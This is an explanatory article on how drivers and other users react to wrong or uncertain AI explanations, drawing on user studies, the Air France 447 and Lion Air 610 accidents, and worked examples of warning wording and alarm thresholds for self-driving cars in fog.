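Some models may need only a suitable way to decline to answer. Fauzan and Surya added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" to their questions, and the models chose it more often as the fog thickened, slightly before accuracy collapsed. For one model, a plain "I don't know" worked less well and became common only after accuracy had fallen. Adding the option takes only a change to the prompt, although a driver still has to understand and act on the hedged sentence. The experiment used five small models and artificial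 fog, and it offered the option in a list. A car that writes its reasons freely would need an equivalent instruction, and would need testing in real fog to see how often it follows that instruction.

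## What people do when an explanation is wrong and nothing says so

A model can write "Road ahead clear" from a useless image with no sign of uncertainty, so some wrong explanations will look exactly like right ones to the driver. The driver may believe the explanation and stay relaxed while the car approaches a vehicle hidden in fog. The driver may also make the opposite mistake and override a car that is driving correctly. Suppose the radar detects a stopped van and the car brakes correctly, but the text gives a cyclist as the reason. A driver who can see that there is no cyclist may conclude that the car braked by mistake and press the accelerator.

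In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) describe two dangers. In the "white-box paradox", a convincing explanation leads someone to follow wrong advice. In the "XAI (explainable AI) halo effect", a bad explanation leads someone to reject correct advice. Driving studies have mostly found distrust, but people tend to believe explanations they cannot easily check.

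### Identical driving, three explanations

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how passengers react when only the explanation is wrong. They showed 232 participants simulated videos, each 10 to 30 seconds long, of a self-driving car in situations such as overtaking a cyclist or avoiding a collision. Each participant watched nine situations in three versions. The car drove identically in all three, and only the explanation, given by a voice and the dashboard, changed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another version gave the right action but the wrong reason, a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The worst version gave the wrong action and the wrong reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

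After each video, participants gave three ratings from 0 to 10 and chose between relying on the car and taking control themselves.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

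The team's statistical model, which allows for differences between people and between situations, gives similar gaps. A wrong reason lowered comfort by 1.08 points, satisfaction by 3.24 and confidence in the driving by 1.46, and it cut the share who would rely on the car by 12 percentage points. When the stated action was wrong too, comfort fell by 1.85 points, satisfaction by 4.16 and confidence by 2.29, and the share who would rely on the car fell by 20 percentage points. All these effects were highly significant.

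Confidence fell about half as much as satisfaction. The fall in confidence surprised the researchers because the driving was always safe and lawful.

Losing confidence in a car after a wrong explanation can be reasonable. If the car's explanations and driving depend on the same perception, a wrong explanation is evidence of a problem that could soon affect the driving. Suppose a car is about to make a dangerous mistake in 1% of situations, and that it gives a wrong explanation in 50% of those and in 5% of the others. By Bayes' rule, a wrong explanation raises the chance of a dangerous mistake from 1% to about 9%. That justifies watching the road more closely, though perhaps not taking over. If wrong explanations are equally common in both kinds of situation, because the text has little to do with the driving, the chance stays at 1%, but a passenger has no way of knowing whether this is the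 case.

When the car misstated its action, participants' satisfaction and confidence were each almost half a point lower if the stated action would have caused a crash.

The study is limited because participants watched online and were in no danger. They also saw each situation with both right and wrong explanations, which probably made the errors easier to notice. The study had no version without an explanation, so the results don't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

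### Detail that exposes errors

Passengers can recognise an explanation as wrong only if it is fairly specific. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) took 39 people on three rides in a virtual-reality simulator. On one ride, the spoken explanations were abstract, with bicycles, vans and cars all called "vehicles" and a traffic light called a "traffic sign". The other two rides had specific explanations, some of which misidentified something (1 of 22 on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other). For example, the car called a pedestrian a cyclist, or said at a green light that it was moving because the light was switched off.

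None of these errors affected the driving. Participants could not take control, but they could press a button whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. After each ride, they rated their feelings on seven-point scales.

| | Abstract | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
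| Feeling of wanting to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |
| Comments calling explanations implausible | 5 | 3 | 25 |

Button presses came to about 0.4 a minute on the first two rides and 1.1 on the third, so the rides' different lengths don't explain the increase. Anxiety and button presses were significantly higher with 50% errors than on either of the other rides. Perceived safety differed significantly only between the two specific rides, and the desire to take over differed significantly only between the abstract ride and the one with 50% errors.

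Passengers felt just as safe with specific explanations that were nearly always right as with vague ones, although the researchers had expected vague explanations to make people feel safer by hiding errors. The vague wording did mislead at least one participant, who wrote that with general terms "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings", when the team had chosen those terms to conceal any mistakes in perception.

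General wording can be accurate, as when a system reports "vehicle ahead" because it cannot tell a van from a car. But reporting "traffic sign" when the system cannot tell whether a light is green hides important uncertainty.

The rides followed different routes through the same simulated town, which may explain some of the differences between them. The team also tracked eye movements and found no link with anxiety, although it compared each person's gaze with only one researcher's.

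### Explanations that are hard to check

The passengers in both studies could see the pedestrian for themselves, but a doctor reading an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) can check an explanation only against their own interpretation of the trace. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) asked 44 cardiology residents and specialists to diagnose 20 electrocardiograms with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. A cardiologist wrote the AI's explanations and made 40% of them wrong or partly irrelevant.

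The doctors rated the wrong explanations only slightly lower than the right ones, and the wrong ones seemed to change fewer diagnoses, but neither difference was statistically significant. By the end, the less experienced readers trusted such systems significantly more than at the start, while the experts' trust had not changed significantly.

With only 44 readers, the study could have missed a real difference. The first five cases all had correct diagnoses and explanations, to avoid creating early distrust. All the wrong explanations belonged to cases of medium or high difficulty, so the effect of a wrong explanation is hard to separate from the effect of a hard case.

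*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) recorded physicians' decisions as well as their opinions. Physicians trusted 50% of the AI's false diagnoses, and they made the most false diagnoses themselves when they saw heat maps. The best format combined a box around the suspicious area with a written report, but 32% of diagnoses were still false and another 20% were partly false. In these cases the AI's conclusion was wrong as well as its explanation, so the harm came from believing the conclusion.

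People may also fail to check an explanation that they could check. In the 2024 study, Cabitza and colleagues gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles, with advice from a simulated chatbot. The advice was right on 13 puzzles, but on six of those it came with a misleading explanation. For one of these six, the advice correctly gave "flowers" as the odd word out, but the explanation described the other words as colours when they were names of flowers.

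When students were given a right answer with a misleading explanation, they were significantly less accurate, but not significantly less confident, than when the explanation was not misleading. Many apparently rejected the right answer without realising that the explanation had misled them. The weakest students were affected most. The sample was small, and the puzzles with misleading explanations may also have been harder.

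*Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment with 160 people on recognising architectural styles. Wrong explanations reduced accuracy while people worked with the AI and also when they later worked alone.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

A trust rating cannot show whether someone relies on a system at the right times, because that depends on whether the system was right on each occasion. A better measure compares two shares:

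appropriate reliance = reliance when the system is right − reliance when the system is wrong

A person scores 100 percentage points if they always rely on the system when it is right and never when it is wrong, and zero if they rely on it equally often in both cases, however much they trust it.

Suppose two groups of drivers each face 100 situations, and the system is right in 80 of them.

| | Group A | Group B |
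|---|---|---|
| Relied when the system was right | 64 of 80 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Relied when the system was wrong | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Total reliance | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0 points | 75 points |
| Good decisions | 68 | 92 |

Both groups rely on the system 80% of the time and might give it the same trust rating. But relying on it puts Group A in danger 16 times and Group B only four times.

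Kaufman and colleagues tested wrong explanations only with a car that always drove correctly, and stated reliance on it fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. Their results cannot show whether wrong explanations would also make people rely less on a car that was about to crash, which would be a benefit. The study by Omeiza and colleagues has the same limitation, because its errors never affected the driving either.

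Ratings can also fail to reflect what people understand. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people learn to predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs that they could not judge by intuition. Highlights marked the part of each graph the AI had supposedly used, and overlapped with the part it actually used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Their ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, so a designer would learn less from ratings when explanations were flawed.

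Agreement with a system isn't always reliance, because the person might have made the same choice anyway. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, dealt with this by recording people's answers both before and after the advice. They used two measures from earlier research:

- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI is right.
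- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI is wrong.

If someone gives ten wrong first answers, receives correct advice on all ten and accepts it six times, their relative AI reliance is 60%. If they give five correct first answers, receive wrong advice on all five and keep four of their answers, their relative self-reliance is 80%. This method suits tasks with a pause between first impression and advice. It is harder to use in a moving car, where the driver's judgement and the car's explanation form at the same time.

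Morrison and colleagues had 136 people identify 12 birds each, with an AI that was right on half of them. Non-experts identified 6% to 8% of the birds correctly alone and 43% to 46% with the AI, less than the 50% they would have reached by always accepting its answer. Experts reached 55% to 57%, better than the AI. Non-experts were more likely to switch to a right answer from the AI when the explanation was also correct. When explanations showed similar birds, their correctness had almost no effect on whether experts switched.

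When the AI's answer was wrong, correct picture-based explanations seem to have made people less likely to keep their own right answers. The coefficient for correctness in the regression is negative, although one sentence in the paper states the reverse. The negative effect is plausible because an explanation counted as correct if its pictures matched the AI's answer. Three matching pictures of the wrong species would make a wrong answer look well supported, while mismatched pictures could expose the error. *Fool Me Once?* likewise found that comparatively correct explanations made wrong clinical advice more persuasive.

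### A misplaced highlight on a chocolate mould

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) measured decisions and eye movements under time pressure. In the second of its two experiments, 30 people inspected images of a chocolate mould with 81 bars, one of which might have a small fracture. A simulated AI first announced whether the mould was faulty. In half of the experiment, a red box then marked the supposed fault. People had five seconds to decide.

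In a tenth of the cases, the AI was right that there was a fault, but the box marked an intact bar. The published error rates show how often people accepted the AI's verdict:

| Verdict and actual state | Accepted without boxes | Accepted with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| "Faulty", fault inside the box | 67.3% | 98.1% |
| "Faulty", fault elsewhere | 70.7% | 45.9% |
| "Faulty", no fault | 9.5% | 6.7% |
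| "Okay", no fault | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| "Okay", but there is a fault | 43.1% | 50.9% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. When the box was in the wrong place, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould instead of 2.6, and they looked at the real fault in 54% of cases instead of 75%. Many checked the box, found an intact bar and wrongly concluded that the AI had raised a false alarm, when the fault was elsewhere in the mould.

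The measure of appropriate reliance weights each row by its number of cases. Adding the boxes raised reliance on the AI from 76% to 91% when it was right and from 26% to 29% when it was wrong. Appropriate reliance therefore rose from 50 to 63 points, even though the misplaced boxes did serious harm. An average over all explanations can hide the effect of wrong ones, so a test should report those cases separately.

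### What decides between belief and distrust

The most important factor is probably whether people can see the truth for themselves, which depends partly on what is wrong with the sensor. If a radar fails on a sunny day, the driver can see through the windscreen that the explanation is false, so the more likely danger is distrust. In fog, neither the driver nor the camera can see the road, so "Road ahead clear" fits everything the driver can see, and the driver is more likely to believe it. The driving experiments mainly tested errors that passengers could see, so they provide little evidence about what people do in fog.

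People can see that an explanation is wrong and still make a bad decision. The factory inspectors could easily see that a box was empty, but they had to search longer to find the real fault. Similarly, a driver may notice at once that there is no cyclist and still not know what the car is braking for.

Expertise in the task helps people resist wrong advice and explanations. Experienced birders rejected wrong advice more often, and stronger students lost less accuracy to misleading explanations. Knowledge of the technology may not help in the same way. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, people who said they knew more about self-driving cars were, on average, more comfortable relying on them and more satisfied with their explanations, but this does not show that they were better at spotting errors.

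Time pressure probably matters too, because checking takes time, but none of these studies compared time limits. In Müller and colleagues' first experiment, where most faults were easier to spot, misplaced boxes raised the error rate by 10 points, compared with 25 in the second. This suggests that wrong explanations cause more errors when people need most of the available time to find the right answer. People may not use extra time to check, though. The cardiology readers completed a web questionnaire without an experimenter present, but still rated wrong explanations almost as highly as right ones.

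People were more reluctant to rely on the car when the stakes were higher, whether or not its explanation was right. In Kaufman and colleagues' model, each extra point of perceived harm on a ten-point scale lowered the share who would rely on the car by about 7 percentage points, while each extra point of driving difficulty raised it by 6. Perhaps people doubted that they could do better themselves in difficult situations. But harmful situations were usually also difficult, so the two effects are hard to separate. Nobody in either driving study could take the wheel, and passengers who say they want control may not take it on a real road.

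## What a warning should say and how it should look

A driver who cannot see through fog cannot check the message "Keeping lane: road ahead clear", so the car has to signal when it may be wrong. Once the software detects that the message may be unreliable, it can change the display in five ways.

| Option | Dashboard in fog | What the driver learns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a confidence level | "Road ahead clear (90%)" | How likely the system rates its claim | 90% sounds safe, and may come from the same useless image |
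| Hedge the wording | "Road ahead appears clear" | That there is some doubt | The doubt could be slight or almost total |
| Mark the affected claim | "Keeping lane. Road ahead clear (not confirmed)" | Which part is in doubt | The unmarked part looks as if the system had checked it |
| State the fault | "Front camera limited by fog" | Why there is doubt | The driver has to work out what the fault affects |
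| Withhold the reason | "Keeping lane" | What the car is doing | The display looks normal |

Drivers can easily misread a percentage, even though it looks exact. In the earlier Bayes example, the 90% came from the training scenes, not the foggy image. A driver who believes that message on ten foggy drives has a 65% chance of being wrong at least once. The driver also can't tell whether the 90% refers to the sentence, the manoeuvre or the camera.

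Marking suits the fog example because only half of the sentence is in doubt. The camera can still detect nearby lane markings but not a vehicle 60 metres ahead. The car can therefore leave "keeping lane" unmarked and mark "road ahead clear" as doubtful, provided it can trace each claim to the sensor readings behind it.

When an explanation may not be faithful to the car's actual reason for acting, the car should report the action and say that no reliable reason is available. If the car slowed because of a speed limit in its map, "Slowing, possibly because of fog" still gives the wrong reason, despite the hedge.

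### Uncertainty displays in driving simulators

Most driving experiments have tested a general indicator of the car's uncertainty rather than a warning attached to an explanation. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed one group of simulator drivers a symbol of an uncertain face when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers had a longer time to collision (the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction) than drivers without the symbol. They also trusted the system more.

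Helldin and colleagues (2013) displayed the car's confidence as seven bars. According to Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, drivers with the bars could spend longer on other tasks and still took over faster than those without. But *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) notes that the bars lowered trust, whereas Beller's symbol raised it. Either change is an improvement only if it brings trust closer to the car's actual reliability.

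Kunze and colleagues tested this with 34 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour while they did a visual search task on a tablet. Fog varied the visibility in four steps between about 1,000 and 91 metres. Half of the drivers saw a display of a beating heart, which sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. Near the end, in the thickest fog, the car asked the driver to take over seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

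| | With heartbeat display | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

The first two differences are statistically significant, but the third is not. The display seems to have helped by preparing drivers before the request. In the 40 seconds of thick fog before it, drivers with the display moved about 22% of their viewing time from the tablet to the road and instruments. The other group could see the same fog, yet their trust and attention hardly changed. People apparently do not infer from bad weather alone that a car's sensors are impaired.

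However, drivers who had the display reported significantly more effort, spent about 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover, and completed fewer search tasks even in clear weather. The display was also more accurate than a real one would be, because the simulator set the heart rate directly from the visibility.

Heesen's *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles* compared uncertainty information with conventional alarms in a simulator study of 50 people. Drivers who received the uncertainty information understood the system more accurately and had better-adjusted trust in it. The comparison is useful because carmakers usually have to choose between an uncertainty display and an ordinary alarm, not between a display and nothing.

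A busy driver may not be able to use fine gradations in a warning. In *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues showed 20 people a strip of lights that changed gradually from red to green with the car's supposed reliability. Fourteen could make out only red, yellow and green, which they took to mean "take over", "pay attention" and "all good". The colours also changed once a second, which confused people.

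In parts of the test, the strip stayed in either its reddish or its greenish range, and the car handled 70% of situations correctly in both conditions. Most participants noticed no difference in the driving, but they reported trusting the car more when the strip was reddish. The paper does not explain this odd result, but it shows that a display can change trust even when it doesn't reflect real performance.

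A gauge for the whole car also doesn't show the source of the uncertainty. If it displays a heart rate of 140, the driver can't tell whether the camera has lost the lane markings or the vehicle ahead. *Multi-Session* describes an alternative, an overlay on the driver's view of the road that shows which objects the car recognizes. The overlay improved situation awareness without changing trust or mental load.

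### How people respond to hedged sentences

Most research on hedged explanations uses text written by language models. Readers tend to take a plain sentence as a confident one. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied heavily on a model's answers with or without words of certainty. If a car reports "road ahead clear" in fog without a hedge, people will therefore tend to read the message as confident.

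Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested hedges with 210 people. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI partner selects and places it out of the person's sight. Participants judged whether the AI had chosen the right piece. When they read only its usual messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell them from the right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece and, where the choice was wrong, an expression of doubt. With these additions, participants accepted only 36% of the wrong placements but still accepted 74% of the right ones. The difference between these two rates, 38 points, is the measure of appropriate reliance used earlier.

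The hedge accounts for only part of the benefit, because the descriptions also gave people something to check. The researchers also knew which placements were wrong, which a system in use does not. When they added hedges based on the model's own uncertainty instead, the benefit disappeared, and they concluded that such hedges can do more harm than good. The model's uncertainty score was higher for a wrong placement than for a right one only about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Misplaced hedges make people doubt good answers and may make unhedged errors more believable.

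Designers should not rely on the language model that writes a car's explanations to signal when they are uncertain. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that language models often hedge, but that their hedges do not reliably match their certainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. The separate image check described earlier is a better basis for adding "not confirmed".

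Wording also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did. Poelitz and colleagues summarise the same experiment as showing a general drop in acceptance with no gain in accuracy.

*From Delays to Densities* (2024) reports that hedges usually make an author less credible, but that readers rated descriptions of medical research as more trustworthy with hedges, perhaps because they expected uncertainty there. Drivers may likewise accept a hedge in fog that would annoy them on a clear day.

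### Marking parts of an answer

Marking individual claims as uncertain avoids casting doubt on a whole explanation, but the one detailed test of this approach gives reason for caution. Villavicencio and colleagues had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, while the others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

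People agreed with the model more when its answers had shaded words. The single score and the diagram did not raise agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also used web searches and links less to check the answers. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy.

One possible reason is that shading a few words makes the rest look verified. The shading also came from each word's probability, which partly reflects the choice between synonyms and is a poor guide to whether a statement is true. Each display estimated uncertainty differently, so the experiment cannot show that the level of detail alone caused the differences.

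Marks also take time to interpret. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that readers of a long answer still have to decide which doubtful parts matter and what to do about them. A driver has no time for that, so a car should mark only claims that affect what the driver does next.

### Explaining a failure to someone who must fix it

A statement of the fault is most useful to a person who has to correct it. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested what the statement should contain. Seventy non-experts watched a simulated robot try to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons, such as a hidden object, an object out of reach or a fault in its motor control. Each person first diagnosed six failures without help and then twelve more under one of five conditions. These are shortened versions of the messages for a hidden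 object:

| Content | Message |
|---|---|
| No explanation | (none) |
| Failed action | "Could not find the object" |
| Failed action and cause | "Could not find the object because it is hidden" |
| Last completed step and failed action | "Finished scanning, but could not find the object" |
| All three | "Finished scanning, but could not find the object because it is hidden" |

Messages that included the cause improved people's diagnoses significantly more than messages with only the failed action, or no message. People also chose the right remedy more often with these messages than with no message. Adding the last completed step helped with diagnosis too, probably because it ruled out the steps the robot had already completed. The full message was especially useful for internal faults, which left no visible sign in the kitchen. However, each condition had only 13 to 15 people, and everyone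 saw their score after each failure, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

*Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), an earlier experiment by the same team, compared three of these conditions with 45 people. Those who read the cause chose the right remedy significantly more often than either of the other groups. But any explanation, even one without the cause, made people more confident and made the task seem easier. A warning like "Could not detect the road" might similarly reassure a driver without helping.

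A fault message can be wrong. In the 2021 study, the researchers trained a network to write the full messages from the robot's internal data. In an office not used in training, it produced exactly the right message about 82% of the time. Some of the wrong messages gave an object's distance as the cause when the fault was in the motor control, so a helper would move the object when the robot needed repair. Messages from the best of ten trained versions helped 41 new participants about as much as messages written by people.

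### Sight, sound and touch

A visual warning competes with the road for the driver's eyes. Krüger, Driessen and colleagues (2020), in *Feeling Uncertain*, tested touch instead, with a belt of 16 small vibrating motors. The position of the vibration around the waist showed which lane a vehicle was approaching from. Its strength depended on T, the time to collision in seconds:

strength = (9 − T) / 9, for T between 0 and 9

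The vibration starts out barely noticeable nine seconds before impact and peaks at impact. In the fog example, where the car is six seconds from the vehicle ahead, the vibration would be at a third of its range.

In a simulated foggy tunnel, the car could identify another vehicle's lane only within 33 metres. Beyond that, the vibrating belt either did not vibrate or moved the vibration back and forth across both possible lanes. Fourteen people drove with both versions, and also on a foggy road where the car could always identify the lane. The table gives the average shortest time to collision with slower vehicles ahead.

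| Signal beyond 33 metres | Shortest time to collision |
|---|---|
| Exact lane | 3.92 s |
| Sweep across both lanes | 2.59 s |
| Silence | 1.24 s |

The drivers were supposed to travel at 120 km/h and the vehicles ahead at 80, so a 33-metre gap would close in three seconds. The sweeping signal could give the full nine seconds' notice, and the extra six seconds probably explain much of its advantage. The experiment therefore shows that an early, vague warning can be better than waiting for certainty, but not that people understand vague signals better than plain ones. The sample was small, and 13 of the 14 drivers were men.

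The vibrating belt reduced perceived workload compared with no signal, whereas the heartbeat display increased effort. One difference is that drivers can feel a vibration without looking for it. Krüger and colleagues also cite a later experiment by Kunze's team, which tested a display at the edge of the driver's vision that added vibration at the highest level of uncertainty. It caused less workload than a display that drivers had to look at directly. In a separate test of vibrating seats, people understood signals of rising uncertainty more easily than signals of falling uncertainty, so vibration may be a poor way to tell drivers that a problem is over.

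The people Faltaous and colleagues interviewed complained that their eyes were already overloaded, but they also considered a visual display the least annoying on long journeys. The team's guidelines recommend showing reliability continuously on a visual display and using sound or touch for takeover requests. The team cites an analysis of earlier experiments in which adding sound or touch to a visual signal improved performance by about 0.4 standard deviations.

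A tone or vibration gets the driver's attention but cannot convey which claim is wrong, so it needs a few words with it. Those words should reach the driver the same way the explanation did. If the car has said "road ahead clear" aloud, a driver watching the road may miss a small mark on the dashboard.

Some warnings from self-driving cars need to reach pedestrians. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) tested two ways for a car to show them how confident it was about giving way. An external display of the confidence level worked better than changes in the car's movement, and pedestrians preferred it.

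### Air France 447 and the meaning of silence

Krüger and colleagues note a problem with warning systems that stay silent when they detect no danger. If the belt also switched off whenever the driver had a good view, the driver could not tell whether it was off or had detected no danger. An airliner accident shows how serious such ambiguity can be.

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, the pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled.

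The stall warning stopped because the computers rejected readings of the wings' angle to the air whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, and the warning could not work without a valid angle. When the pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the airspeed readings became valid and the warning started again. The crew could have thought that the plane had recovered when the warning stopped, and that lowering the nose was a mistake when it restarted. The pilots never mentioned the warning, so nobody knows how they interpreted it. The BEA recommended a review of how the warning works at very low measured speeds.

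A warning must never end merely because its input has failed. The system should keep the last alarm on display and add that it can no longer check the condition. For example, a car's fog detector that uses the front camera stops working if the camera sends no image. If the fog message then disappears, the driver will think the fog has lifted. The message should change to "Fog check not working".

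The same report describes a related problem with the flight directors, bars on the pilots' displays that show which way to steer. The bars disappeared and reappeared several times, and the BEA thought they might have led the crew to believe their actions were right. It recommended reviewing when the bars should reappear and whether the crew should have to switch them back on. Similarly, a car that has withdrawn the message "road ahead clear" should not restore it after a single good camera frame.

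### The missing alert on the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, a recently replaced sensor on the left side read the wings' angle to the oncoming air about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automatic system that relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

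The aircraft had a second sensor on the right, and Boeing had intended an "AOA DISAGREE" (angle of attack) message to appear if the two differed by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds. But the software activated this message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which most airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017 and postponed the fix to a later software update. The KNKT listed the missing message as a contributing factor. The aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight, but without the message, that crew could not report it and maintenance staff lacked a clue pointing to the sensor.

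This suggests that a warning about a basic sensor should not depend on an optional feature, and that the maker should confirm the warning works in every version it sells. If a monitor is missing or switched off, the display should show that. Otherwise, a driver whose car lacks a fog check would take the absence of a fog message as a sign that fog is not a problem.

Even a working "AOA DISAGREE" alert would have given the pilots only part of what they needed. It would not have shown that an automatic system was using the faulty reading to move the tail, or what to do about it. The pilots did get messages that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, but those disagreements were effects of the bad sensor and did not identify it.

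### The content of a useful warning

For a car in fog, a complete warning would contain:

- **What is impaired:** the front camera's range, because of fog.
- **Which claims no longer hold:** "road ahead clear", but not "keeping lane".
- **What the system will do:** slow to a speed at which it can stop within the distance it can check.
- **What the person must do:** watch the road, get ready to brake, or brake now.
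- **When it ends:** after the camera has recovered and the system has checked the road again.

All five can't always fit into one message. People read about four words a second, so an 18-word warning takes four and a half of the five seconds that the driver in the fog has before braking must begin. The more urgent the situation, the more the message should concentrate on what the driver must do. Here are three untested versions of the fog message:

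| Severity | Text | Sound and touch | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: camera range 120 m | "Fog: camera range 120 m, no vehicle found. Holding 90 km/h. Keep watching the road." | None | Clears when normal range returns and stays stable |
| Serious: camera range 50 m | "Fog: camera range 50 m. Cannot confirm road is clear. Slowing to 50 km/h. Be ready to brake." | One tone | "Camera range restored", after a fresh check of the road |
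| Critical: no sensor can check the road ahead | "Brake now. No view ahead." | Spoken words and seat vibration | Stays until the driver has control and has slowed the car |

The speeds follow from the camera's range. With a two-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car needs 112.5 metres to stop from 90 km/h and about 47 metres from 50 km/h. In mild fog, where the camera can check 120 metres, the car can therefore keep its speed and limit its claim to that distance. In serious fog, it has to withdraw the claim and start slowing without waiting for the driver to finish reading the warning.

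In the critical case, the car removes "road ahead clear" and every other explanation from the dashboard, and starts braking while it warns the driver. The warning text takes just over a second to read. The car can show details about the camera once it has slowed down.

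## When to warn: thresholds, false alarms and time to respond

Even a well-worded warning is useless if it comes too late or if the driver has learned to ignore it. Requiring stronger evidence before warning reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more faults. The right threshold depends on how common faults are, how much harm each kind of error does and how long the driver needs to respond.

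### How often an alarm is right

Let p be the share of cases that are bad, r the recall and f the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are right is then

r p / (r p + f (1 − p))

Priyadershi and Frtunikj treated a change in the explanation as an alarm and tested it under light camera noise. The alarm caught 78.7% of the unsafe planned paths and went off for 4.1% of the safe ones. Because 18.8% of the paths in the test were unsafe, 82% of the alarms were correct. Unsafe paths are much rarer on an ordinary drive. The table applies the same detection and false alarm rates to 10,000 cases.

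| Share of cases that are bad | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 1,480 | 400 | 333 | 82% |
| 1% | 79 | 21 | 406 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 410 | 2% |

The alarm is equally good at telling bad cases from safe ones in all three rows. Most of its alarms are false in the lower rows because there are so many more safe cases. For half of the alarms to be correct when 1% of cases are bad, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 4.1% to 0.8% with no loss of recall.

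The number of false alarms also depends on how often a system checks its explanations. If a car checked once a second and the errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 4.1% would mean a false alarm about every 24 seconds. A carmaker that tests a warning mainly on faulty sensors could easily overlook this, because few of the test cases could produce a false alarm.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

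Suppose the system estimates a probability q that its explanation is dangerously wrong. Let M be the cost of a missed fault and F the cost of a false alarm, and assume that a correct warning prevents the harm. Staying silent then costs q M on average, and warning costs (1 − q) F. Warning is the cheaper choice when

q > F / (F + M)

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the system should warn whenever q exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If a miss does 200 times as much harm, the threshold is about 0.5%. When misses are this much worse than false alarms, even an ideal warning system will often be wrong when it warns.

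Many detectors produce a score instead of a probability. For example, a fog detector's score might average 0 when the camera can see the road and 2.5 when it can't, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. This detector is about as accurate as the alarm in the first table. If the camera can't see the road in 1% of cases, the results per 10,000 cases are as follows, with each false alarm counted as a penalty of 1.

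| Warn when the score exceeds | Missed | False alarms | Total cost if M = 1 | Total cost if M = 20 | Total cost if M = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1,571 | 1,577 | 1,704 | **2,907** |
| 2 | 31 | 225 | 256 | **842** | 6,396 |
| 3 | 69 | 13 | **83** | 1,396 | 13,843 |

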